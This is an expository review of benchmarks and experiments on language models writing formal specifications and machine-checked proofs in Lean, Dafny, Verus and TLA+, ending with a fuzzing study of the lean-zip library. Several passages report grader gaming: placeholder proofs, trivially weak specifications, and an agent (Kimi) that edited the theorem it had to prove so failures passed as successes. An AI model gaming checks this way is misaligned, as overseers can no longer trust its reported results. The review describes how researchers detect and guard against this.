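A grader has to check more than whether the tool reports an error. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Dafny and Verus have similar commands that assume something without proof. A model could also weaken the postcondition until it is trivial. *QEDIA* (2026) describes proofs about quantum programs in Lean. As a precaution, its workflow fixes the theorem before anyone tries to prove it, lists the axioms the proof depends on, and searches the text for placeholders and for options that bypass the kernel.

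### What people wrote for the benchmarks

Verina, by Ye and colleagues, is a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks. The researchers translated 108 of them from Dafny, 49 by hand and 59 with a model whose output they corrected. The other 81, which are generally harder, came from students in a theorem-proving course. Each task has an English description, a program, a precondition and a postcondition, and at least two of the researchers reviewed it. They wrote proofs for only 46 tasks, because Lean can check a model's proof without a reference proof.

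The tests in Verina check the specifications as well as the programs. One task is to remove the element at a given position from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, counting from 0, the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification must accept this output (a positive test) and reject wrong ones such as [1, 2, 4] and [1, 2, 4, 4] (negative tests). The median task has five positive tests and twelve negative ones.

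When Verina came out in May 2025, the best model, with one attempt per task, wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, sound and complete specifications for 51.0%, and valid proofs for 3.6%. A specification counted as sound and complete if it matched the reference as far as proofs and tests could show. For the proofs, the models received a correct program and its specification. The later version of the paper reports 72.6%, 52.3% and 4.9% for OpenAI's o3.

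VeriBench starts from Python programs. The version that Amrollahi and colleagues used has 153 tasks, including 55 from HumanEval, 32 functions from Python's standard library and 12 security tasks. Every task has a specification, a reference program with a proof, and unit tests, all in Lean.

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, also test whether a model can work out the specification. They adapted 161 of the 164 HumanEval tasks to Lean. For each task, the model has to:

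1. write a specification based on the English description;
2. prove that it is equivalent to a specification written by a person, which the model couldn't see in the first step;
3. write a program;
4. prove that the program satisfies the person's specification.

Two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them. Without the second step, a model could choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. Thakur and colleagues give an example from FVAPPS, an older benchmark in which a model wrote the specifications. One task is to find the cheapest way to win an election, but a program that always returns 0 provably satisfies the specification.

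A specification can also reveal the program. For example, if it defines the Fibonacci numbers by a rule that Lean can run, a model can copy the rule into its program and the proof becomes trivial. CLEVER avoids this by using logical statements that Lean can't execute. Each specification took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 to review, or about 107 hours for the whole benchmark.

No system tested on CLEVER solved more than one of its 161 tasks within the limit of ten minutes per task. The one task that several systems solved was to add two integers. Its hidden specification requires that subtracting both integers from the result gives zero.

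Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" for writing a program and its proof from a given formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks and software documentation, and had models translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. On most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and saw the error messages from the previous one. These are the success rates, leaving out FVAPPS because of its weak specifications:

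| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Verina tasks solved by at least one model | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| HumanEval tasks solved by at least one model | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |

The large differences remain when the tasks come from the same source, so harder tasks in Lean don't fully explain them. In Dafny, the solver does much of the proving. Verus also has a solver, but its programs use machine integers, so a proof has to rule out overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had seen little Verus code in training, and that their training in Lean was mostly on mathematics. They add that a person writing a Lean proof gets constant feedback, whereas the models got it only five times per task.

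Some of the solved tasks were easier than intended. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

### The Stanford experiment

Amrollahi and colleagues argue in a position paper that coding benchmarks should require proofs. To measure how much tests leave unchecked, they had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write one program for each task in Verina and VeriBench. They gave the models the specification but not the reference program.

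A program that still didn't compile after three retries counted as a pipeline failure. If it compiled but failed a test, it counted as a bug caught by the tests. For each remaining program, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program satisfied its specification. If it failed, it had up to 50 more to prove the opposite, by finding a permitted input for which the program gives a wrong result. Programs with neither kind of proof went into a fifth category, "prover-limited".

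| | Claude, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Claude, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, neither proved | 113 (60%) | 101 (53%) | 59 (39%) | 43 (28%) |

Of the 382 programs that passed the tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong. The experiment therefore provides no example of the tests accepting a bad program. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the rest are probably correct, but they still consider the missing proofs a problem because a user has no machine-checked reason to trust these programs.

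The lack of refutations is weak evidence that the programs were correct, since the models had to find failing inputs themselves. Amrollahi and colleagues write that no Lean tactic searches for counterexamples, but Ye and colleagues had already used one called "plausible", which tries generated inputs, to check specifications in Verina. Running it on the 316 undecided programs would have been an easy way to look for bugs.

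Their second piece of evidence is six bugs from SWE-bench. For each bug, they modelled the relevant code in Lean as it stood before and after the developers' fix, and wrote a specification that the fixed version satisfies and the old one violates. The specifications are short, with a median of 28 lines.

One of the bugs was in a function in the mathematics library SymPy that generates derangements, which are rearrangements of a list in which no element keeps its old position. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, which made no difference if the original was already sorted. But given the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position.

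Amrollahi and colleagues write that these specifications distinguish the buggy code from the fix, while the project's tests can't. The claim about tests is true only of those that existed before the fix, because every SWE-bench task comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Someone who has read the bug report can write either a test or a specification that catches the bug. The specification covers all inputs, so it would also catch related mistakes that the new test misses.

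These specifications are partial, as the paper notes. For example, a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy the specification for derangements. The proofs are also about simplified Lean models of the Python code. In one case, the Python program produces two identical rows of numbers when the second should be the negative of the first, but the Lean model produces only one row. Amrollahi and colleagues chose the six bugs from about twenty attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that didn't fit the rest of the project.

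### Better tools, many more proofs

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested coding agents on the same kind of task. In a preliminary experiment, they gave several provers the reference programs from Verina, leaving out six tasks that turned out to contain errors:

| Prover | Proved, out of 183 |
|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent, built on Claude Code | 159 |
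| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 136 |
| Aristotle, a specialised proof-search system | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write proofs | 34 |
| grind, an automatic Lean tactic | 33 |

The tactic in the last row uses no language model, yet it proved slightly more programs than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Stanford experiment. The programs were different, since Opus 4.6 had to prove ones it had written itself. But Amrollahi and colleagues also tried reference programs on 20 Verina tasks, with ten retries, and the success rate stayed below 10%. So the low success rates seem to be due more to their procedure than to the programs or the model.

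For the main experiment, Sosso and colleagues ran three agents on CLEVER, with one attempt at each step. The agents proved programs correct against the human-written specifications as follows:

| Agent | All 161 tasks | 78 tasks without known defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 104 | 70 (90%) |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 105 | 72 (92%) |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 53 (68%) |

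The best system in the original CLEVER paper had solved 14 of 161 tasks. CLEVER's strictest criterion also requires a proof that the two specifications are equivalent. By that criterion, the three agents solved 55, 56 and 35 tasks, compared with one before.

The agents had up to an hour per attempt, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower hardware. They could edit their Lean file piece by piece. A connection to Lean let them see errors and unfinished goals as they worked, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems. They also had written instructions on proof techniques. A typical proof attempt by Claude took about seven minutes and cost $1.17.

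Sosso and colleagues also had to guard against cheating. Kimi often changed parts of the file it wasn't supposed to touch, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. This made some failures look like successes until the researchers made the harness restore the original text.

### Tokens, retries and feedback

The amount of text the models could write doesn't explain the difference. Amrollahi and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) per reply, or about 205,000 over 50 attempts at a proof. Claude Code and Codex typically wrote only 7,000 to 28,000 tokens per task attempt, though they read between 0.6 and 1.7 million, mostly the growing record of their own work.

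The number of retries doesn't explain it either. Claude took a median of 27 turns per proof attempt and GPT-5.4 took 36, and a single turn might be just a theorem lookup.

The 4,096-token limit on each reply probably mattered more. In the Stanford experiment, every reply had to contain a whole proof. Thakur and colleagues' handwritten proofs for a few CLEVER tasks ran from 10 to 225 lines, and the longest might not fit within the limit, especially if the model reasons in writing first. An agent can save a half-finished proof and work on one gap at a time.

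Tools probably helped as well, but no experiment separates their effect from the effect of the longer replies. In the closest thing to a controlled test, Ye and colleagues found that, with the same number of attempts, models that saw Lean's error messages proved more programs than models that started afresh each time. Even so, the best success rate after 64 rounds was 20.1%, and the Stanford experiment also gave models the error messages, so the agents' additional advantage must come from something else, such as seeing unfinished goals or searching for theorems.

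Time was a more obvious constraint on the original CLEVER results. The ten minutes had to cover all four steps, but Claude Code's median times for these steps add up to about 16 minutes. The models were also older. But the models' age can't be the main reason in the Stanford experiment, because Sosso and colleagues used Opus 4.6 too. They also ran GPT-5.1, the other Stanford model, as an agent on 16 CLEVER tasks, and it produced a valid specification, a program and a proof for 11.

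Amrollahi and colleagues expected a better prover to shrink the undecided category, but they described their figures as a lower limit on the gap between tests and proofs, measured on the easiest tasks. The agents' results show that the gap is much smaller than that limit for tasks of this kind. A prover-limited result may therefore reflect a weak prover rather than a wrong program.

Even a perfect prover might be unable to verify some correct programs. In one CLEVER task, the program has to follow the Collatz sequence until it reaches 1. Each even number in the sequence is halved, and each odd number is tripled and increased by 1. Proving that the program always finishes would require proving the Collatz conjecture, which Sosso and colleagues list as an open problem. The obvious program may be right for every input, but it would fail a benchmark that requires a proof.

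### Whether benchmarks must require proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues begin by saying that coding benchmarks must require proofs, but they conclude only that leading benchmarks should include some tasks with proofs, without abandoning tests. This milder claim is easier to defend, because a valid proof covers all the inputs that a test suite leaves out.

One objection to the stronger claim is that most software has no formal specification. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a benchmark's specifications can be reused for every model, so the effort per evaluation soon becomes small. This is a good answer for benchmarks, and CLEVER's 40 minutes per task is far less than the 40 hours that maintainers spent on each FrontierCode task. But a developer who needs a single program can't spread the work of specifying it over many uses. Amrollahi and colleagues also say that changes spanning several files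 remain an open problem.

An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the old one. They can replace the whole algorithm as long as the results stay the same. Nobody has to write a postcondition, but any bug in the old program becomes part of the specification. The method also doesn't help with new features, which have no old version to match.

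Another objection is that specifications contain errors too, and tests are a good way to find them. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications were flawed, and CLEVER's makers agreed after reviewing the cases. Claude proved that 104 programs met their specifications, but 34 of these were for tasks with such flaws. Those 34 programs may still be correct, because a correct program can satisfy a specification that is too weak, but the proofs don't show that they are.

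One of the flawed specifications is an example that Thakur and colleagues chose to illustrate their method. The function should return "true" if a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most *w*, and "false" otherwise. The specification has four conditions:

- if the result is true, the list reads the same in both directions;
- if the result is true, the sum is at most *w*;
- if the list doesn't read the same in both directions, the result is false;
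- if the sum is greater than *w*, the result is false.

The last two conditions restate the first two, and none of the four requires the result to be "true". A function that always returns "false" therefore satisfies the specification. A single test with the list 3, 2, 3 and a limit of 9 would expose the problem, because the answer should be "true".

Thakur and colleagues made a different mistake on a conference poster about CLEVER. Their sample specification for a sorting function requires the input list, rather than the output, to be sorted. No function can satisfy this for the list 2, 1, so testing any unsorted list would reveal the error.

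Verina's positive and negative tests may be one reason its specifications are more reliable than CLEVER's. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues found errors in 6 of 189 Verina tasks and in 17 of the 49 CLEVER tasks they examined. Some of these errors were in the reference programs, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the tests may not fully explain the difference.

Tests don't find every error in a specification either. Sosso and colleagues found 80 defective tasks in CLEVER, while a study they cite found only 18 using property-based testing. They found most of the 80 when an agent tried to prove the human-written specification equivalent to one it had written independently. Trying to prove programs correct led Claude to only 44 of the 81 tasks that the researchers finally classed as defective, including one with a faulty helper function. On most of the others, Claude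 wrote a program that satisfied the flawed specification.

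## When a model writes the specification: SysMoBench and related experiments

People wrote CLEVER's specifications, and about half turned out to be flawed. Someone who can't write a formal specification might ask a language model for one, but a proof checker can't verify that the result matches what that person wanted.

A model specifying a function that returns the largest element of a list might write the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every element, but leave out the requirement that the result occur in the list. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) uses this example and notes that the postcondition accepts 20 as the answer for 5, 2, 10. It also accepts the earlier program that always returns a huge number, and a program with the more ordinary mistake of starting the provisional result at 0. For the list −3, −1, −2, the latter program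 returns 0, which is wrong but at least as large as every element.

A specification can also be too strong. If the postcondition required a non-negative result, it would reject the right answer for −5, −2, −10. This is usually less harmful than a specification that is too weak, because the proof of a correct program then fails and somebody looks for the reason, whereas a weak specification produces no failure to investigate.

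### Describing real systems in TLA+

For large systems, people often prove things about a simplified description of the code, as Amrollahi and colleagues did with the SWE-bench bugs. The results apply to the real code only if the description matches it.

Amazon, Microsoft and other companies write such descriptions in TLA+, a language for systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ description consists of variables, their starting values, and actions that change them. For a lock, the variables record whether it is taken and what each thread is doing, and the actions are requesting, taking and releasing it. A tool called TLC goes through the states these actions can produce and checks properties known as invariants, for example that two threads never hold the lock at once.

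Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, had language models describe eleven real systems in TLA+. These range from a queue with 175 lines of code to the 5,360 lines with which the servers of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, elect a leader. The model gets the source code and a list of actions to describe. The benchmark then checks:

- whether the description is valid TLA+ (syntax);
- whether TLC can run it (runtime);
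- whether its actions change the state as the real code does (conformance);
- whether it has the properties that the system should have (invariants).

The team later reran the benchmark with newer models and reported the results in the SIGOPS article *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*. Most models scored near 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

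Many of the failures came from models describing a textbook version of the system. Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, and it uses Raft, a published method for getting servers to agree on changes. The team had asked Claude, for example, to describe how Etcd uses Raft. The description passed the syntax check and TLC ran it, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd's code.

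Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper's leader election contained two errors of this kind. Each ZooKeeper server keeps the votes it receives in a map with one entry per sender, so a new vote from the same sender replaces the old one. The description instead added each new vote to a set, as textbooks on formal methods often do. If server B first votes for A and then for C, the real code keeps only the vote for C, while the described server keeps both and may count both.

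The other error concerned messages from a later election round. A real server advances its own round number and then processes the message. In the description, a server couldn't process such a message, so the description ruled out states that the real system enters in every election.

### How SysMoBench measures conformance

To measure conformance, someone adds logging statements to the system's code and runs it to record the state before and after each action. A language model matches the names in the description with those in the log. In the newer version of the benchmark, TLC then checks, for each recorded step separately, whether the described action can lead from the state before to the state after. This gives a pass rate for each action. In the ZooKeeper example, steps in which a sender changes its vote fail the check because the described action always keeps the old vote.

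A description can have the right properties and still not match the code. In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4's better description of Etcd scored 92% on invariants but only 15% on conformance. A third of the described actions never ran successfully, which probably made the invariants easier to satisfy.

The method checks only what happens in the recorded runs. In one run, the code for a certain kind of lock request in the operating system Asterinas never executed, so TLC could not check that action. The method is also better at finding descriptions that leave out real behaviour than ones that allow too much. An action that could lead from any state to any other would pass the check at every step, just as "at least as large as every element" accepts every correct answer. The invariants would probably expose such an extreme case, but they may miss descriptions that allow only slightly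 too much.

The 46% applies to language models without an agent's tools. As with Lean proofs, tools seem to make a big difference. SIGOPS reports that Claude Code and Codex are already good at the task, and that Specula, an agent the team is building for it, gets full conformance and invariant scores on all the current tasks. These tasks aren't very varied, though. A blog review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) points out that five of the seven distributed systems are essentially variations on consensus or leader election.

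### Translating mathematics into Lean

Two further studies concern mathematical statements, not programs, but specifications can contain the same mistakes.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models translate false statements faithfully. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that experts had marked as correct, and had a language model alter each step to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translation must have changed the step's meaning.

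One correct step is that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 45. Changing 45 to 51 makes it false. The translation system Kimina made *x* a real number in the correct version but a natural (whole) number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

All four systems trained specifically for translation often turned false steps into provable statements. On the harder problems, Goedel did this most often and was also the best at translating correct steps. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the mistake is a side effect of training these systems to produce correct Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made it much less often. The method can't detect every change of meaning. For example, a system that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every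 false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

A program's precondition can be impossible to satisfy in the same way, but this seems to be rare. *VerusEval* examined 7,081 model-written specifications whose programs Verus had verified. Only 104 (1.5%) had either an impossible precondition or a postcondition that every output satisfies.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a Lean statement that compiles also has the intended meaning. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks. 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% counted as faithful, which required at least 9 points out of 10 from each of two model judges. (An earlier version of the study gave 89.5% and 60.5%.) Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but were not counted as faithful. They found 13 of them faithful, so the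 model judges were somewhat too strict but right about most of the translations they failed.

Much of the gap appeared when the model was given Lean's error messages. Adding this feedback to plain GPT-5.2 raised the number of compiling translations from 54 to 203, but the number of faithful ones only from 45 to 127. The messages help a model fix statements that don't compile, but they don't flag a statement that compiles with the wrong meaning.

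Newer models do much better, even with a single attempt and no tools. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found real errors in only four. However, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

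### Model-written specifications in Verus

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write Verus specifications for 581 Codeforces problems. They checked each specification with four kinds of tests, which they illustrate with a simpler task. In that task, a program must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there.

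| The specification must | Example | Faulty specification that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| accept valid inputs | the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | requires each number to be larger than the last |
| reject invalid inputs | the list 3, 2, 3 | doesn't require the list to be sorted |
| accept correct outputs | −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | doesn't allow −1 |
| reject wrong outputs | position 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | doesn't require the *first* position |

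The valid inputs and correct outputs came from the official contest tests. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors submit to break each other's programs. The precondition must reject any hack that Codeforces ruled invalid, and the postcondition must reject any wrong answer that a program gave on a hack.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only what a specification must accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, but about a quarter of those passing specifications also accepted things they should have rejected.

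Models can often solve problems that they can't specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which every input had a single correct output and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model had written correct Python programs for 153 of them. When it judged 191 of its own specifications that compiled but had failed at least one test, it rated 49 (25.7%) as correct.

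*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a much better result for 110 Dafny programs. When checked by hand, 106 of the model-written specifications were logically equivalent to those written by experts. Three of the others had preconditions that were too weak. One of these allowed an empty array, which the task description ruled out but the program handled safely. These tasks were probably easier than the Codeforces problems.

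### Ways to check a specification

Measuring coverage doesn't show whether the tests of a specification include enough wrong outputs. Prasetya and colleagues had 24 models write preconditions and postconditions for 40 Python tasks. Their hand-written tests covered every branch of the reference programs, but adding automatically generated tests showed that 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 answers that had passed were wrong. Only a wrong output can reveal that a postcondition is too weak, and a correct program never produces a wrong output, however many of its branches the tests cover.

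Prasetya and colleagues got wrong outputs by running deliberately broken versions, or mutants, of each reference program. One tool made the mutants and another generated inputs for them. Whenever the reference postcondition rejected a mutant's output, that output became a test case that the model's postcondition also had to reject.

Whether this method works depends on which mutants the tool produces. Suppose again that the postcondition for the list function requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. The version that stops one element early returns 0 for the list 0, 1, and the postcondition correctly rejects this result. To expose the missing requirement, the tool has to produce a mutant whose result is too large, such as the version that starts at 0.

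*VerusEval* measured how many errors in a specification such tests find. It altered correct specifications in 943 known ways, and its tests detected 82% of the changes. For example, they missed the deletion of the requirement *N* > 0 from a precondition. Every invalid input in the tests also broke another requirement, such as that the list have length *N*, so the altered precondition still rejected them all. The tests also missed all 72 changes that made a postcondition stronger, because the program happened to satisfy the stronger version too.

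CLEVER requires a proof that two specifications are equivalent because such a proof covers every input, but someone has to write the second specification as a reference. In *VerusEval*, only 63% of the specifications that passed the tests were proved equivalent to the reference. The others may still be correct, because the prover may have failed or the reference may be faulty. *VerusEval* reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36.

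One of these references, for a function that returns the smallest element of an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 model-written specifications that Verus had accepted for this task did require it. After the team repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to it. Agreement between several models can reveal a mistake in a reference, although the models may also all make the same mistake.

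If a formal description can run, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend running it and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some translation errors with little effort but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. For a stronger connection, Tolmach and Klaus prefer a conventional translator based on a precise definition of the programming language. Fixing a mistake in one of the translator's rules corrects every translation that uses the rule, whereas a language model's translations have to be corrected one at a time.

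Even a perfect translation reproduces the program's bugs, so it can't show that the program does what people want. It also doesn't help with code outside the description, such as the parser in the compression library lean-zip, which the library's proofs didn't cover.

People can also read the specification and compare it with what they want, but experienced readers disagree. In one sample that three people reviewed for Zhang and colleagues, each pair of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. One statement in the study was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The agent's Lean version looks like a direct translation, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but doesn't contain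 the identity. The reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and one of the two model judges gave it 10.

### How much work a specification takes

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects language models to make it practical to prove ordinary software correct. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. If models write the proofs, people only have to get the specification right, which Kleppmann calls "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. Developers could then stop reading the code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

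This argument assumes that checking a specification is easier than checking the code. The specification of a large system can be much shorter than its code. In SysMoBench, one model-written specification of ZooKeeper's leader election had 141 lines, while the code had 5,360. But a specification can be short because it leaves things out. It can also be longer than the code, as with a simple lock in Asterinas, where the specification had 219 lines and the code had 186. As the matrix example shows, a reader also has to know how the formal language defines each term.

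Tolmach and Klaus think that writing specifications is now the bottleneck and will remain expert work. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide which property matters, such as memory safety or the order in which items come out. They also have to decide which operations count as a single step and whether the program can run out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4's specification took years of expert work, while Kleppmann uses the same project to show how much work proofs take. Neither breaks down the project's 20 person-years. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have an interest in the value of this expertise.

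SysMoBench also considers this expert work and estimates that a description of a real system takes months to years to write. Preparing the automatic checks for a new system took about four days, mostly for the logging. When the code itself is the standard, checking a description can therefore take much less time than writing one by hand, but there is no such shortcut for checking whether the code does what its users need.

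Kleppmann agrees that reading and writing specifications takes expertise, but suggests that language models could translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation "manageable". The results for the newest models on textbook mathematics support this view, but those for programs are less encouraging so far. In *Verus-SpecGym*, even the best model got the specification wrong for more than a fifth of the problems, and a user who can't read Verus would have trouble telling which ones.

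## A proved compression library and the bugs found around it: lean-zip

Some specifications are easy to understand without training, such as that decompressing a compressed file should return the original file. In early 2026, AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip in Lean and proved a theorem to this effect. In April, another agent attacked the library and found two bugs, both in code that the proofs didn't cover.

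### How the agents built it

Countless programs compress data with zlib, a library written in C. Its core method, DEFLATE, replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier copies and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

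1. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean.
2. This version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved the main properties of the Lean version as theorems.
4. Work began on a faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one.

De Moura, who created Lean, writes that the tests confirmed "behavioral equivalence" with the original. No test suite can confirm that much.

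*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) reports about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged pull requests on the project between February 19 and April 22. De Moura published the main theorem early in that period, on February 28.

The theorem covers every compression level and every input shorter than 1 GiB (2^30 bytes). Compressing such an input and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original data.

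The size limit comes from the proof and isn't required by compression itself. De Moura explains that it bounds the proof's "fuel", a step counter that guarantees a function will stop, and that Claude chose a limit that was sufficient. In a later form of the theorem, which Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller chooses the maximum output size and the theorem holds for any input up to that size. Such a limit also helps protect against attackers who make tiny files that expand enormously when decompressed.

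### What a round trip leaves open

A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, because decompressing would always give back the original, even though nothing would be compressed.

The two functions could also share a mistake. If both used the same wrong table of codes, every round trip would succeed, but lean-zip and other programs couldn't read each other's files.

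De Moura also reports round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip, which wraps the same data in a different header and checksum. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* adds that the proofs cover Huffman codes, DEFLATE's variable-length codes, and the checksum CRC-32. The additional round-trip theorems have the same weakness as the first, though, and neither account describes a theorem about output size. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip follows the standard format is that it passed zlib's tests. Proving the faster version equivalent to the current one won't change this, because the faster version would inherit any misreading of the format along with the round-trip property.

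A more important gap for security is that the theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed. It doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with a file from a stranger, which may be damaged or malicious.

### 105 million attempts to crash it

Fuzzing is good at finding malicious files. In an April experiment described on kirancodes.me, a blogger had a Claude agent look for vulnerabilities in lean-zip. The blogger first deleted all theorems, specifications and documentation, so that evidence of the proofs wouldn't lead the agent to give up early, and removed the optional connection to the original C library. This left Lean code for DEFLATE, gzip, and the archive formats ZIP and tar.

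The agent used AFL++, a fuzzer that repeatedly alters sample files and keeps the altered versions that reach new parts of the program. It also used AddressSanitizer and Valgrind, which detect when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects undefined behaviour in the C code that the Lean compiler generates. Finally, it ran two tools that analyse program text and wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks on zlib.

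Sixteen fuzzers ran in parallel for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found four inputs that crashed it, and these crashes revealed two bugs. None of the tools found a memory error in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip.

One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for basic jobs such as allocating memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, because each array begins with a 24-byte header. But a 64-bit number can't be larger than 2^64 − 1, and a sum that exceeds this starts again from zero. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, too few for the header, and then copies data from the file into memory that belongs to something else. An attacker may be able to use such an error to take control of a program. The midpoint calculation in Java's binary search overflowed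 in a similar way.

A 156-byte ZIP file that listed its compressed size as 2^64 − 1 bytes could trigger the overflow. A five-line Lean program unrelated to compression could also trigger it. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the blogger published the results.

The other bug was a denial of service, which let an attacker crash the program. Lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers in a ZIP file, tried to allocate as much memory as the declared size of the contents without checking the file's actual length. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) would make the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program compares the two sizes first.

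The archive parser had no theorems. Even a round-trip theorem for archives wouldn't have exposed the bug, because Lean proofs normally assume unlimited memory. Someone would have had to state the requirement that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains.

No theorem about lean-zip's own code could have ruled out the overflow, because it was in the runtime. The runtime, the compiler and the proof checker are all part of the trusted base, which the proofs assume is correct.

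### Whether the bugs count against the proof

One reading of this result is that the proofs held wherever they applied. The blogger compares it with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested the C compiler CompCert on random programs generated by a tool called Csmith. CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. By the blogger's account, the study found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation steps but found some in the front end, which had no proof.

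The CompCert study is better evidence for the value of proofs than the lean-zip experiment. Csmith compares how the same program behaves when compiled by different compilers, so it can detect the wrong translations that CompCert's proof is supposed to rule out. The lean-zip experiment looked for crashes and memory errors, which the round-trip theorem doesn't cover. Lean mostly prevents memory errors even in unproved programs, by requiring evidence that an array position exists or checking it while the program runs. The unproved archive parser had no memory errors of its own either. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system for the clean result. To find out how much the proofs contributed, someone would have to fuzz an unproved Lean version of zlib as well, and compare the decompressed data with the originals.

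The other reading is that people run the whole program. When someone opens a malicious ZIP file with lean-zip, the parser and the runtime handle the data before any proved code does, so a correct decompressor doesn't protect them from bugs in those parts. The blogger had introduced lean-zip as verified "end to end" and described the stripped copy as purely verified code, although it included the parser.

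Both readings are right about the facts, but the second matters more to anyone deciding whether to install the library. The first helps people looking for bugs spend less time on the compression code and more on file handling, where both of these bugs came from a single unchecked number.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

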